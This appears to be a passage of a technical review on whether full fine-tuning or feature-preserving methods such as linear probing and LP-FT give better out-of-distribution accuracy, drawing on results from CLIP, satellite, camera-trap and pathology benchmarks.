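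The ImageNet-21K and LAION-2B models also differ in how they were pretrained, but the pattern holds among models all pretrained on captions. Three CLIP models with the same architecture, pretrained on 100 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images, started with average OOD accuracies of 38.6%, 42.6% and 48.7%. Full fine-tuning lowered these accuracies by 7.3, 23.8 and 33.0 points. The second model started 4 points higher than the first and lost 16.5 points more.

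Feature distortion from an untrained output layer probably doesn't explain the collapse in the table, since those models already had a trained output layer for the ImageNet classes. LP-FT, the remedy for an untrained layer, reduced the LAION-2B model's loss only from 38.1 to 37.1 points. The researchers leave the mechanism open. They find that the collapse is severe only when the fine-tuning set is small, and their own sets are small; ImageNet-A, for instance, has only 7,500 images.

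The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. The main experiments use stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW, another common training algorithm, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still fitted the fine-tuning data. The two caption-trained models in the table again lost the most, but the LAION-2B model kept about 57% average accuracy, well above the ImageNet-1K model's 44%. Stronger models therefore still lose more with the AdamW settings, but they no longer end up worse than weaker ones.

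These results support the part of the claim about strong features, since full fine-tuning reduces OOD accuracy more when pretraining has provided more of it. They support the part about weak features much less, because full fine-tuning beat only the probe, and didn't do so on every network.

### Poorly aligned images

Average accuracy over a dataset can hide large differences between its images. A pretrained model may represent most photographs of dogs well but do badly on one where the dog is at the edge of a crowded street. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts test images by how well the pretrained model already handles them. Its results are the main evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning wins whenever pretrained features are weak.

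The experiments use DomainBed, a collection of five datasets, each with several types of image called domains. OfficeHome, for example, has 65 kinds of object in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. TerraIncognita has wildlife pictures taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Each model is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the remaining one, so the test is OOD. All the models start from the same CLIP-type network, pretrained on 400 million captioned images.

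For each test image I, Teterwak and colleagues take a caption T that names the correct class, such as "A photo of a giraffe", and compute

AlignmentScore(I, T) = ⟨f_I(I), f_T(T)⟩ / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖)

where f_I and f_T are the lists of numbers that the pretrained model gives for the image and the caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is higher when the image and the caption match more closely. It uses the model as it was before fine-tuning.

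Teterwak and colleagues inspected samples from each range of scores and found that many images with very low scores had the wrong label, so they discarded every image below 0.15. They also dropped the few images above 0.4, which often contain the class name as printed text. They call the remaining images poorly aligned if they score below 0.21 and well aligned otherwise. They chose 0.21 by eye, as the point where the accuracy of fine-tuned models starts to rise steeply, and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective.

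The label filter removes many correctly labeled images and leaves some mislabeled ones in. Between 0.10 and 0.15, about a third of the sampled images in DomainNet and TerraIncognita had wrong labels, compared with 9% in VLCS and 5% in PACS, two datasets with a handful of everyday classes. Since most images in that range had correct labels in every dataset, the filter discards many of the valid images that the pretrained model handles worst, which would have been the most severe test of the claim. Between 0.15 and 0.20, 23% of the sampled TerraIncognita images still had wrong labels.

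Teterwak and colleagues use full fine-tuning as their baseline. Besides LP-FT, they test four methods for preserving pretrained features. MIRO ties the model's intermediate features to those of the pretrained model. Attention tuning trains only the attention layers. VL2V-SD trains the model to reproduce a mixture of CLIP's image and text outputs. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and also uses the pretrained text encoder during training.

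| Method | Well aligned, average | Poorly aligned, average | Poorly aligned, VLCS | Poorly aligned, TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (no training) | 79.0 | 48.1 | 80.2 | 4.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 76.4 | 16.5 |
| LP-FT | 72.0 | 47.7 | 70.7 | 23.1 |
| Attention tuning | 78.4 | 51.8 | 76.1 | 20.3 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 73.7 | 18.5 |
| VL2V-SD | 81.6 | 53.7 | 79.1 | 15.9 |
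| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 80.7 | 19.9 |

On the poorly aligned images, every method that preserves pretrained features has a higher average than full fine-tuning, though LP-FT leads by only 0.7 points. These leads are smaller than on well-aligned images, with MIRO's falling from 10.6 to 5.4 points and CLIPood's from 13.6 to 10.1. Poor alignment therefore reduces the average benefit of preserving features but doesn't eliminate it.

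Preserving pretrained features may not fully explain these leads. Teterwak and colleagues also test model parameter averaging, which trains all the weights with no penalty for moving them and averages their values over training after the first 600 steps. It reached 53.0% on the poorly aligned images, 6 points above full fine-tuning and slightly above MIRO, but was about 2 points below MIRO on the well-aligned ones. The average includes weights from fairly early in training, so it may stay closer to the pretrained model than ordinary fine-tuning does.

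### The datasets where full fine-tuning did better

Full fine-tuning beat some preserving methods on two of the five datasets, VLCS and TerraIncognita. Both results look less convincing when broken down by domain.

On the poorly aligned part of VLCS, full fine-tuning scored 76.4%, against 73.7% for MIRO and 70.7% for LP-FT. These figures give equal weight to four domains of very different sizes. In one of them, Caltech101, every method's accuracy is a multiple of one fifteenth, so the domain probably contributes about 15 images. Full fine-tuning classified all of them correctly, while MIRO seems to have missed two and LP-FT three. MIRO's two apparent errors account for full fine-tuning's lead over it, since without Caltech101 MIRO averages 69.4% and full fine-tuning 68.6%.

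On TerraIncognita, full fine-tuning beats VL2V-SD by 0.6 points, which is too little to support a conclusion. LP-FT's lead of 6.6 points over full fine-tuning comes almost entirely from one camera location, L46, where LP-FT scored 44.9% and full fine-tuning 20.5%. On the well-aligned images from L46, full fine-tuning did better, scoring 37.5% to LP-FT's 18.2%. The poorly aligned images contain a different mix of animals, so LP-FT may simply have predicted some species more often, which would help on one set and hurt on the other.

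Teterwak and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the variation between seeds is unknown. Other experiments suggest it can reach a few points. Kumar and colleagues, for example, report a 90% confidence interval of ±2.2 points over three runs of full fine-tuning on DomainNet. Differences of that size in a single domain or dataset are weak evidence for either side.

Hyperparameter choices could matter more than seeds, and they may have favoured the preserving methods. Teterwak and colleagues used the default settings of an existing code base, including a learning rate of 0.00005, and the values that each method's inventors recommend, rather than tuning on each dataset. According to *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, researchers who fine-tune CLIP for robustness usually choose rates around 0.00001. Full fine-tuning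 has no other restraint on how far the weights move, so a high rate could hurt it more than it hurts MIRO. Consistent with this, full fine-tuning ended up 8 points below the zero-shot model on well-aligned images. A tuned baseline would probably narrow the gaps, but we can't tell from these results whether it would close them.

### What weak zero-shot accuracy implies

Zero-shot accuracy depends on the captions as well as the features, so low accuracy doesn't always mean that the features are weak, and it isn't by itself a reason to choose full fine-tuning. The features may separate the classes well even if the caption embeddings point in the wrong directions, and in that case training a new output layer is enough.

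A low AlignmentScore is even weaker evidence, because the score measures only how well an image matches the correct caption, not how well it matches the competing ones. The zero-shot model correctly classified 905 of the 1,065 poorly aligned images in PACS, or 85%. The score also tends to be low when the object is small, except on TerraIncognita. An image of a small car in front of a large building can score low even if the model represents cars well.

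The most useful cases are domains where the zero-shot model fails. The table shows the seven domains with the lowest zero-shot accuracy on poorly aligned images.

| Domain | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | MIRO | CLIPood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita, location L38 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| DomainNet, Quickdraw (rough line drawings) | 0.0 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| TerraIncognita, location L100 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 37.9 |
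| TerraIncognita, location L43 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.6 |
| TerraIncognita, location L46 | 6.6 | 20.5 | 44.9 | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| DomainNet, sketches | 21.2 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 25.8 | 31.3 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 24.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 39.6 | 44.4 |

Full fine-tuning beats CLIPood, the strongest single preserving method, on 4 of DomainBed's 22 domains, and three of them are among the five domains with zero-shot accuracy below 7%. This somewhat supports the claim. Quickdraw fits it best, because the methods that stay closest to CLIP do worst there. The margins are only a few points, though, and LP-FT still does slightly better than full fine-tuning.

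The OfficeHome clip art is a counterexample. The zero-shot model gets only a quarter of these images right, yet MIRO beats full fine-tuning by 11.5 points and CLIPood beats it by 16.3. The pretrained features evidently contain a lot of information that classifying with captions alone doesn't use, and full fine-tuning appears to lose some of it.

TerraIncognita shows why full fine-tuning may not win even when the pretrained model really fails. Teterwak and colleagues trained a reference model on labelled images from all four locations, including the test location, and it reached 83.2% on the poorly aligned images. Those images therefore contain enough information to identify most of the animals, or at least to reproduce their labels. No method trained only on the other locations exceeded 25%. Some of what the reference model learned seems to be missing from the images at the other locations,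 or too rare there to learn, and unfreezing the weights cannot supply it.

Low zero-shot accuracy shows that the model matches images to class names poorly, but not whether a linear layer could separate the classes or whether the model could learn the missing features from the training images. A linear probe on the poorly aligned images would help answer the first question, but Teterwak and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

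## What happens on satellite and camera-trap images?

Researchers have applied both linear probing and full fine-tuning to two *WILDS* datasets whose images CLIP handles badly. FMoW-WILDS is the satellite dataset from the opening example. iWildCam contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, sorted into 182 classes. Its OOD pictures come from cameras not used in the training set, so the backgrounds and lighting are new.

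Researchers usually score iWildCam with macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for zebras, for example, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's "zebra" labels that are correct and the share of actual zebras that the model labels "zebra". Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The iWildCam scores below are macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

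### Features learned from satellite images

Kumar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on about 20,000 FMoW images from North America and tested it on images from Africa and Europe. The network had been pretrained on FMoW images without their labels, using MoCo-TP, a variant of MoCo. FMoW covers the whole world, so the pretraining images presumably included many from Africa and Europe.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretrained features can be near-ideal when the pretraining data cover both the ID and the OOD inputs, so these conditions favour preserving them. On FMoW, full fine-tuning scored 56.5% ID and 32.0% OOD, while the probe scored 49.1% ID and 36.6% OOD. LP-FT scored 51.8% ID and roughly matched the probe OOD at 36.8%. FMoW was the only one of six training sets on which LP-FT did worse ID than full fine-tuning.

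The probe's OOD lead is not very secure. Full fine-tuning averaged 32.0% over three runs, with a 90% interval of ±3.5 points, so the upper end is only about a point below the probe. The order also reversed when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping time by OOD accuracy: full fine-tuning rose to 40.2% (±3.1) and the probe only to 37.1%. Full fine-tuning's 8-point gain was about twice the next largest on any dataset. So some of the fully fine-tuned networks worked well in Africa and Europe, but selecting by ID validation accuracy missed them. A team with labels only for North America would still have done better with the probe.

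Feature distortion predicts that ID features move more than OOD features, which fits FMoW less well than the other datasets. Kumar and colleagues measured this movement on five datasets, and FMoW was the only one where full fine-tuning moved the OOD features further (0.0562, against 0.0487 for the ID features). The features of African and European images therefore did change, though perhaps not in a useful way.

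### Features learned from web images

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the same methods starting from CLIP, whose pretraining images came from the web. They used a ViT-B/16 transformer, ran each method five times, and chose settings by ID validation accuracy. They also applied this procedure to ImageNet, so the datasets can be compared within one study.

| Method | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD |
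|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.4 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 68.3 | 58.7 |
| Probing | 48.2 | 30.5 | 44.5 | 31.1 | 79.9 | 57.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.5 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 81.4 | 54.8 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 68.6 | 39.4 | 48.6 | 35.3 | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| LP-FT | 68.4 | 40.4 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 81.8 | 60.5 |

The FMoW OOD column gives accuracy in the region where the model does worst, and the ImageNet OOD column gives average accuracy across five ImageNet variants.

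On FMoW, full fine-tuning beats the probe by 8.7 points OOD, the reverse of the order Kumar and colleagues found. On iWildCam, it leads by 3.9 points. The 95% intervals on these four scores are at most ±0.7, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. These results are much stronger evidence that freezing features can reduce OOD accuracy than the MoCo-v1 result on animal photographs, which has no error bars.

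On iWildCam, full fine-tuning led by 3.6 points ID and 3.9 points OOD, so its full advantage carried over to the new cameras. On FMoW, its lead shrank from 20.3 points ID to 8.7 points OOD, although the two figures aren't quite comparable because only the OOD one is for the worst region.

On ImageNet, the same CLIP network gave the usual finding, with full fine-tuning beating the probe by 1.5 points ID but trailing it by 2.4 points OOD. Goyal and colleagues used the same architecture, optimizer and kind of initial output layer for all three datasets, so none of these can by itself explain why the order changes. The datasets do differ in how close their images are to CLIP's pretraining data. Zero-shot accuracy, a rough guide to this closeness, is far higher on ImageNet than on FMoW, and the zero-shot model is barely usable on iWildCam.

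The kind of shift also differs. Several of the ImageNet variants consist of sketches, art or unusual photographs, which are common on the web. CLIP's pretraining data probably cover these OOD images better than ImageNet's own photographs do, so changing the features risks losing information that helps on them. The web has fewer images like those in FMoW or iWildCam, whether ID or OOD, so the pretrained features hold less useful information that could be lost.

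The same reasoning fits the result from MoCo-TP, whose pretraining data included satellite images from around the world. On this reading, frozen features do well OOD when pretraining covered the kind of images in the test set. The probe beat full fine-tuning on satellite images when its features came from satellite images, so satellite imagery doesn't in itself favour full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning has an advantage only over frozen features. The penalty and LP-FT, the two methods in the table that keep weights or features near their starting values without freezing them, were within 1.2 points of full fine-tuning's OOD accuracy on both datasets. Averaging the fully fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights raised OOD accuracy on ImageNet from 54.8% to 61.3%, but brought no gain on FMoW or iWildCam when Goyal and colleagues chose the mixture by ID validation accuracy.

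### What else differs between the two FMoW experiments

Pretraining is not the only difference between the experiment that the probe won and the one that full fine-tuning won.

| | Pretraining on satellite images | Pretraining on web images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | MoCo-TP | CLIP |
| Architecture | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| Labelled training images | About 20,000, from North America | Standard *WILDS* training set, from all regions |
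| OOD test images | Africa and Europe | Later years, all regions |
| OOD score | Accuracy over both regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| Initial output layer for full fine-tuning | Random | Built from the class names |
| Tuning | Six learning rates, batches of 64 | AdamW, sweep over learning rate and weight decay, batches of 256 |

The initial output layer is a possible explanation, because Kumar and colleagues attribute feature distortion to a random one. Goyal and colleagues instead started full fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which might have protected the features. But that classifier is only 20% accurate on FMoW, so it is not well aligned with the task. On ImageNet, where it is far more accurate, full fine-tuning still did worse than the probe.

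Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *lo-fi*. Their method fine-tunes several copies of a network separately and averages the weights at the end. They applied it to a larger CLIP model on FMoW and iWildCam, starting from the zero-shot output layer as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy was worse, so they switched to an output layer from a linear probe. The same switch helped ordinary fine-tuning much less. So the zero-shot layer seems to be a slightly poor starting point on these datasets, and it is unlikely to be the reason that full fine-tuning beat the probe.

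The choice of training regions is a more serious problem. In the standard split, the ID and OOD images both cover all regions, although Goyal and colleagues describe them as differing in continent as well as time. Their model was therefore trained on some labelled African images, while the model of Kumar and colleagues was trained on none. Those images might supply the variation that full fine-tuning needs to learn a missing feature, and full fine-tuning might then perform best regardless of the pretraining.

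The ID scores partly support this explanation. The two probes scored about the same ID, at 49.1% and 48.2%, but full fine-tuning reached 56.5% in one experiment and 68.5% in the other. The comparison is rough because the test images differ, but it suggests that the frozen features were similarly useful, and that full fine-tuning had more to learn from a larger, worldwide training set or made better use of it with a transformer.

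On iWildCam, though, full fine-tuning beat the probe by 3.9 points on OOD cameras that had no images in the training set. Overlap between training and test locations therefore can't be the whole explanation for fine-tuning's advantage.

These results suggest that the distance between the pretraining data and the task's images matters, but they don't show how much of the reversal on FMoW it explains. A cleaner test would compare two networks of the same architecture, one pretrained on satellite images and one on web photographs, after adapting both to the same North American images.

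### Staying close to a poor zero-shot model

If CLIP's starting point is poor on these datasets, a method that keeps pulling the network back toward it should do badly. CaRot is one such method. It trains the network partly to match the outputs of a teacher, a second copy of the network that begins as the zero-shot model and changes slowly during training. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested CaRot alongside full fine-tuning, their own method StarFT, and CAR-FT, which penalizes changes in how the model responds to the context of an image.

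| Method | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.4 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68.6 | 40.2 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| CAR-FT | 68.4 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 37.0 |
| CaRot | 51.9 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 29.2 |
| StarFT | 68.4 | 41.0 | 50.1 | 37.1 |

CaRot beat full fine-tuning by more than 4 points on average across four ImageNet shifts, but trailed it OOD by about 13 points on FMoW and about 6 on iWildCam. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which initially misclassifies most of the images. CaRot also did much worse ID, so the network failed to learn much of the task even without a shift. Kim and colleagues took the teacher's settings from the original CaRot paper, and a weaker pull toward the teacher might have hurt performance less.

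StarFT shows a subtler form of the problem, in which OOD performance falls while ID performance barely changes. The method uses captions with irrelevant details, such as "in the mountains", and keeps the fine-tuned model's responses to them close to those of the zero-shot model. The comparison leaves out captions that name the correct class, so that the fine-tuned model doesn't learn the zero-shot model's poor predictions for that class. When Kim and colleagues put those captions back, the OOD score on iWildCam fell from 37.1 to 35.0, while the ID score fell only from 50.1 to 49.8.

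CAR-FT and StarFT both tie the network to the zero-shot model in some respect, and both did at least as well OOD as full fine-tuning. Evidently, what a method preserves matters as well as how strongly it preserves it. But their leads are 2 points at most, and Kim and colleagues give no error bars for them. They also report two different ID scores for full fine-tuning on iWildCam, 45.2 and 47.2, in separate comparisons, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of that size. CaRot's losses are too large for this doubt to apply.

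### How far satellite images are from web images

FMoW is a single satellite dataset, and others may be closer to CLIP's pretraining data or further from it. *SATIN* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2023) combines 27 satellite and aerial datasets and tests more than 40 image-text models on them, nearly all without training on such images. One pixel covers 6 centimetres of ground in the sharpest images and a kilometre in the coarsest. The best of the eight main models, pretrained on 2 billion captioned images, scored 52% overall. This score is a geometric mean over the datasets, so a few very low accuracies reduce it more than they would reduce an ordinary average.

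Accuracy varied widely by dataset, with each of the eight models scoring at least 40 points higher on its best dataset than on its worst. Accuracy approached 90% on WHU-RS19, a set of land-use images with half-metre pixels. It was barely above chance on Canadian Cropland, where the model has to tell ten crops apart from images with ten-metre pixels. Larger models did better on the easy datasets but hardly any better on some of the hard ones.

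On false-colour images, which show near-infrared light as red, a model pretrained on 88 million images scored 58%, while one pretrained on 2 billion scored 31%. This reversed the usual advantage of a larger pretraining dataset. Roberts and colleagues suggest that such images may favour models less closely fitted to natural photographs.

Satellite images are therefore not all equally far from web images. If performance depends on how well the pretraining data covers the images, frozen CLIP features should do best on datasets like WHU-RS19 and worst on ones like Canadian Cropland. Zero-shot scores can't confirm this, since they also depend on the captions. Models trained on labelled crop images do far better than chance on Canadian Cropland, so those images contain enough information to separate many of the crops. We would need a probe to find out whether CLIP's frozen features also contain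 that information.

Roberts and colleagues also tested a small CLIP model further trained on about 13,000 captioned satellite and aerial images. It scored 9.9 points higher than the same model without that training, and higher than every larger model in the comparison. Only one of the 27 datasets shared images with the extra training data, so the gain extended well beyond the images the model had trained on. CLIP can therefore improve on satellite images with a modest amount of data, but the improvement may not have required new features. The model may have learned to match existing features to the right words, and Roberts and colleagues did not compare ways of adapting it.

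### Models pretrained for Earth observation

Several groups now pretrain large models on satellite data, often with measurements that ordinary photographs lack, such as infrared. This shortens the pretraining distance, so methods that preserve pretrained features should do relatively well with these models on new regions. Two studies report results consistent with this. *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) reports that parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of weights, match or beat full fine-tuning and generalize better to regions outside the training data.

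The other study, *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026), tests two Earth-observation models, Prithvi and TerraMind, on marking out farm fields. Across regions, fine-tuned encoders do worse than frozen ones, the same pattern that Kumar and colleagues found. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for frozen features in general.

The audit also gives the frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of each model the same decoder, the network that turns the encoder's features into a map with a label for every pixel. Benchmarks often give the frozen encoder only a linear output layer and the fully fine-tuned one a whole decoder, so an apparent gain from fine-tuning may come from the decoder. The audit's decoder has 2.75 million weights for Prithvi and 2.16 million for TerraMind.

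Kenya is the exception, with a training set of only 155 image tiles in which about 0.1% of the pixels were positive. The frozen encoders scored 0.10 to 0.12 lower than full fine-tuning in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive pixel above a random negative one. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they marked almost every pixel as negative. Changing the threshold would not close this AUROC gap, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

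This is surprising, because people usually expect full fine-tuning to fail on small training sets. The review *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) warns that it may overfit them. But the training tiles seem to come from Kenya too, which would make this an ID result. It would then show that the frozen features were hard to use with so few positive examples, not that full fine-tuning works better in an unfamiliar region.

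Earth-observation papers are also harder to compare because they use the term "fine-tuning" loosely. *OlmoEarth* (2025) uses it for a recipe that trains only the new decoder for the first 20% of the epochs and then all the weights. On the paper's research benchmarks, the decoder is a single linear layer, so this recipe is close to LP-FT. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore not evidence for full fine-tuning from a random output layer. The difference could matter most on new regions, where Kumar and colleagues found LP-FT 4.8 points ahead of full fine-tuning on FMoW.

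Full fine-tuning substantially changes even encoders pretrained on satellite images. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) scores how much of the pretrained structure in each layer's weights survives full fine-tuning. Averaged over encoders and four benchmarks, the score was about 0.51 through the early and middle layers and 0.66 in the last sixth of the network. These scores measure only weights, so they don't show whether the changes help or hurt on new regions. But they suggest that training only the last few layers would freeze the layers that full fine-tuning changes most.

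## What happens on medical images?

A medical classifier often has to work in hospitals that supplied none of its training labels, where scanners, staining and patients may differ. Pretrained features can fail there in two ways. A model pretrained on natural images may lack the features that separate diseased tissue from healthy tissue. A model pretrained on medical images probably has those features, but they may also carry a site signature, meaning traces of the hospital, scanner or staining process. Changing the features could help in both cases, but training would have to add the missing features in the first case and remove the site signature in the second.

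### Natural-image features in an unseen hospital

*Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) compared ImageNet pretraining with training from scratch on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and found that pretraining added little accuracy. The study tested whether to pretrain at all, not how to adapt a pretrained network to a new hospital.

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, come closer to addressing the second question. They used Camelyon17, a *WILDS* dataset of small microscope images of lymph node tissue with and without tumour. The training set has 302,436 images, and the 34,904 OOD images come from a hospital not in the training set. They also trained on subsets of 3,000, 15,000 and 30,000 images, with equal numbers from each class.

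CLIP can't do this task without further training. Given captions for "normal" and "tumor" patches, it classified 51.6% of the OOD images correctly, while guessing would give about 50%. The next table shows Singh and colleagues' results from adapting a ViT-B/16 CLIP model. The "few labels" columns average over the three subsets.

| Method | Few labels, ID | Few labels, OOD | All labels, ID | All labels, OOD |
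|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 84.9 | 77.3 | not reported | not reported |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 76.2 | 99.2 | 87.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 91.2 | 87.7 | 99.5 | 94.3 |

With few labels, full fine-tuning beats the frozen features by 6.3 points ID and 10.4 points OOD (in the new hospital). The claim implies this larger OOD lead when the pretrained features lack something that the training images can supply.

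WiSE-FT does badly here because it averages the fine-tuned weights with those of a model that performs at chance. With all the labels, this averaging lowers performance by about 24 points both ID and OOD. The loss is easy to notice from ID validation accuracy. When Singh and colleagues used it to choose α, they got α = 1, which is plain full fine-tuning.

Better tuning of the classifier on frozen features could have closed part of the 10-point gap, though probably not all of it. Singh and colleagues searched over learning rates, weight decay and training length for full fine-tuning but used fixed settings for the classifier on frozen features. On a smaller network, they tried three simple classifiers on the same frozen features, and average OOD accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 75.7%.

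The results in the LP-FT row are less reliable. LP-FT's ID accuracy fell from 87.6% to 81.3% to 76.1% as the number of labelled images rose from 3,000 to 30,000, which suggests poor training settings more than any harm from preserving features. Its OOD accuracy also had a standard deviation of 6.6 points over two runs with 3,000 images, compared with 0.2 for full fine-tuning.

### The same hospital with other natural-image models

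Other natural-image models give results less favourable to fine-tuning than CLIP does. Singh and colleagues also tested DINO and MSN, two transformers pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels. Averaged over the three subsets, a linear classifier on frozen DINO features reached 84.3% OOD, 7 points above frozen CLIP. DINO learned from far fewer images than CLIP, presumably with no more tissue among them, so a large difference between the pretraining images and the medical images doesn't by itself make frozen features useless.

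For these two models, Singh and colleagues compared frozen features with LP-FT on the subsets. The table gives OOD accuracy.

| Labelled images | DINO, frozen | DINO, LP-FT | MSN, frozen | MSN, LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| 15,000 | 83.9 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 75.8 |
| 30,000 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

Training all of DINO's weights after the probe (LP-FT) lowered OOD accuracy at every subset size. With MSN, it raised accuracy at two sizes and lowered it at one. LP-FT changes the pretrained features less than full fine-tuning from a new output layer does, so these results don't show how full fine-tuning would have performed on the same subsets.

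With the whole training set, DINO scored 81.8% OOD with full fine-tuning, 90.4% with LP-FT and about 92.0% with WiSE-FT, which here averages the weights of the probed and LP-FT models. So frozen DINO features with 3,000 labelled images did better in the new hospital than a fully fine-tuned DINO with a hundred times as many. But full fine-tuning may have done worse because of its settings. Singh and colleagues took these from *WILDS*, including a learning rate of 0.001, whereas they used 0.0001 for LP-FT after a search. The choice of optimizer also affects results on Camelyon17.

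As the number of labels grew, OOD accuracy with frozen DINO features fell by almost 4 points, and with frozen MSN features it fell slightly. This is possibly because a linear layer trained on more data fits the peculiarities of the training hospitals more closely. Such drops are hard to detect from ID accuracy. Across the ImageNet-pretrained models that Singh and colleagues trained, ID accuracy explained only half of the variation in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 (R² = 0.50), compared with 94% on ImageNet.

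In this first situation, then, full fine-tuning has one clear win, from CLIP. Frozen features have a smaller one over LP-FT, from DINO.

### Pathology models that encode the hospital

Most recent work on tissue images starts from pathology foundation models, which learn from large collections of digitized tissue slides, usually without labels. Researchers then train small classifiers on the frozen features. The pretraining data is close to the target images and the features are strong, so the usual finding would favour freezing them.

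The features of pathology foundation models also identify the hospital an image came from. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), de Jong and colleagues could predict the medical centre from the features with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten models they examined. When classifiers using these features made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of another class from the same centre. De Jong's paper, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), reports that the features cluster more strongly by centre than by tissue or cancer type.

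*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 20 models with PathoROB, a benchmark covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. No model was fully robust. According to HealthCapital's report on the same study, *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, linear probes on any model's features could identify which medical centre most image patches came from.

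PathoROB's main measure is the robustness index, which looks at an image's nearest neighbours in feature space. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives the definition. For each image i, find the k images with the most similar features, leaving out any from the same physical sample. Then count two kinds of neighbour:

- SO_i is the number with the same biological class but from another centre.
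- OS_i is the number with another class but from the same centre.

The index pools these counts over all images:

RI = Σ SO_i / Σ (SO_i + OS_i)

Suppose a tumour image from hospital A has ten neighbours. Three are tumours from A, four are tumours from other hospitals, two are normal tissue from A, and one is normal tissue from another hospital. The first three and the last one don't count, because their class and hospital either both match the image's or both differ. That leaves four neighbours with the same class but another hospital (SO) and two with another class but the same hospital (OS), so the index is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. An index of 0.5 means the two kinds are equally common. An earlier version of the index was a ratio that could exceed 1, and Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models to score above 1.

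The value of k affects the result. For each model, PathoROB finds the k that gives the best nearest-neighbour classification of the biological classes, then evaluates all the models at the median of those values. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692.

### How a linear layer uses the site signature

A site signature in the features does no harm if the output layer gives it no weight. Whether that happens depends on the labels.

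Let y be +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. The first frozen feature is y plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², so it is an imperfect tumour detector. The second is the site signature, which is +1 for images from hospital A and −1 for images from hospital B. The two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and ρ is the correlation between site and label. Least squares then gives the two features the weights

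a = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + σ² − ρ²) and b = ρσ²/(1 + σ² − ρ²).

If tumours are equally common at both hospitals, ρ is 0 and the site gets no weight. But suppose 80% of A's images show tumours and 20% of B's do, perhaps because A is a cancer centre. Then ρ is 0.6, and with σ² = 1 the weights are 0.39 for tissue and 0.37 for site, so an image gets a higher tumour score if it comes from hospital A.

This raises ID accuracy to about 88%, compared with 84% for a layer that uses only the tumour detector. Suppose a third hospital's scanner leaves the same signature as A's, and half of its images show tumours. The layer that uses the site signature still detects 97% of the tumours, but it marks 48% of the normal images as tumours. Its accuracy falls to 75%, while the layer that uses only the tumour detector stays at 84%.

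Using the site would lower the training loss in ordinary full fine-tuning on the same images too. Fine-tuning might still help by making the tumour detector less noisy. If it cut σ² from 1 to 0.25, the weight on the site would drop to 0.17 and accuracy at the third hospital would rise to about 97%. But if fine-tuning mainly strengthened the site signature, or found new ones, accuracy there would not improve and could get worse. The labels alone don't determine which of these happens.

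Scanners can also cause errors when ρ is 0. A new scanner may shift every image's features by roughly the same amount, and if part of that shift lies along the tumour direction, the layer's scores for all images shift together. Training data from one scanner don't include this shift, so neither a probe nor full fine-tuning can learn from them to cancel it.

### Training the features to ignore the scanner

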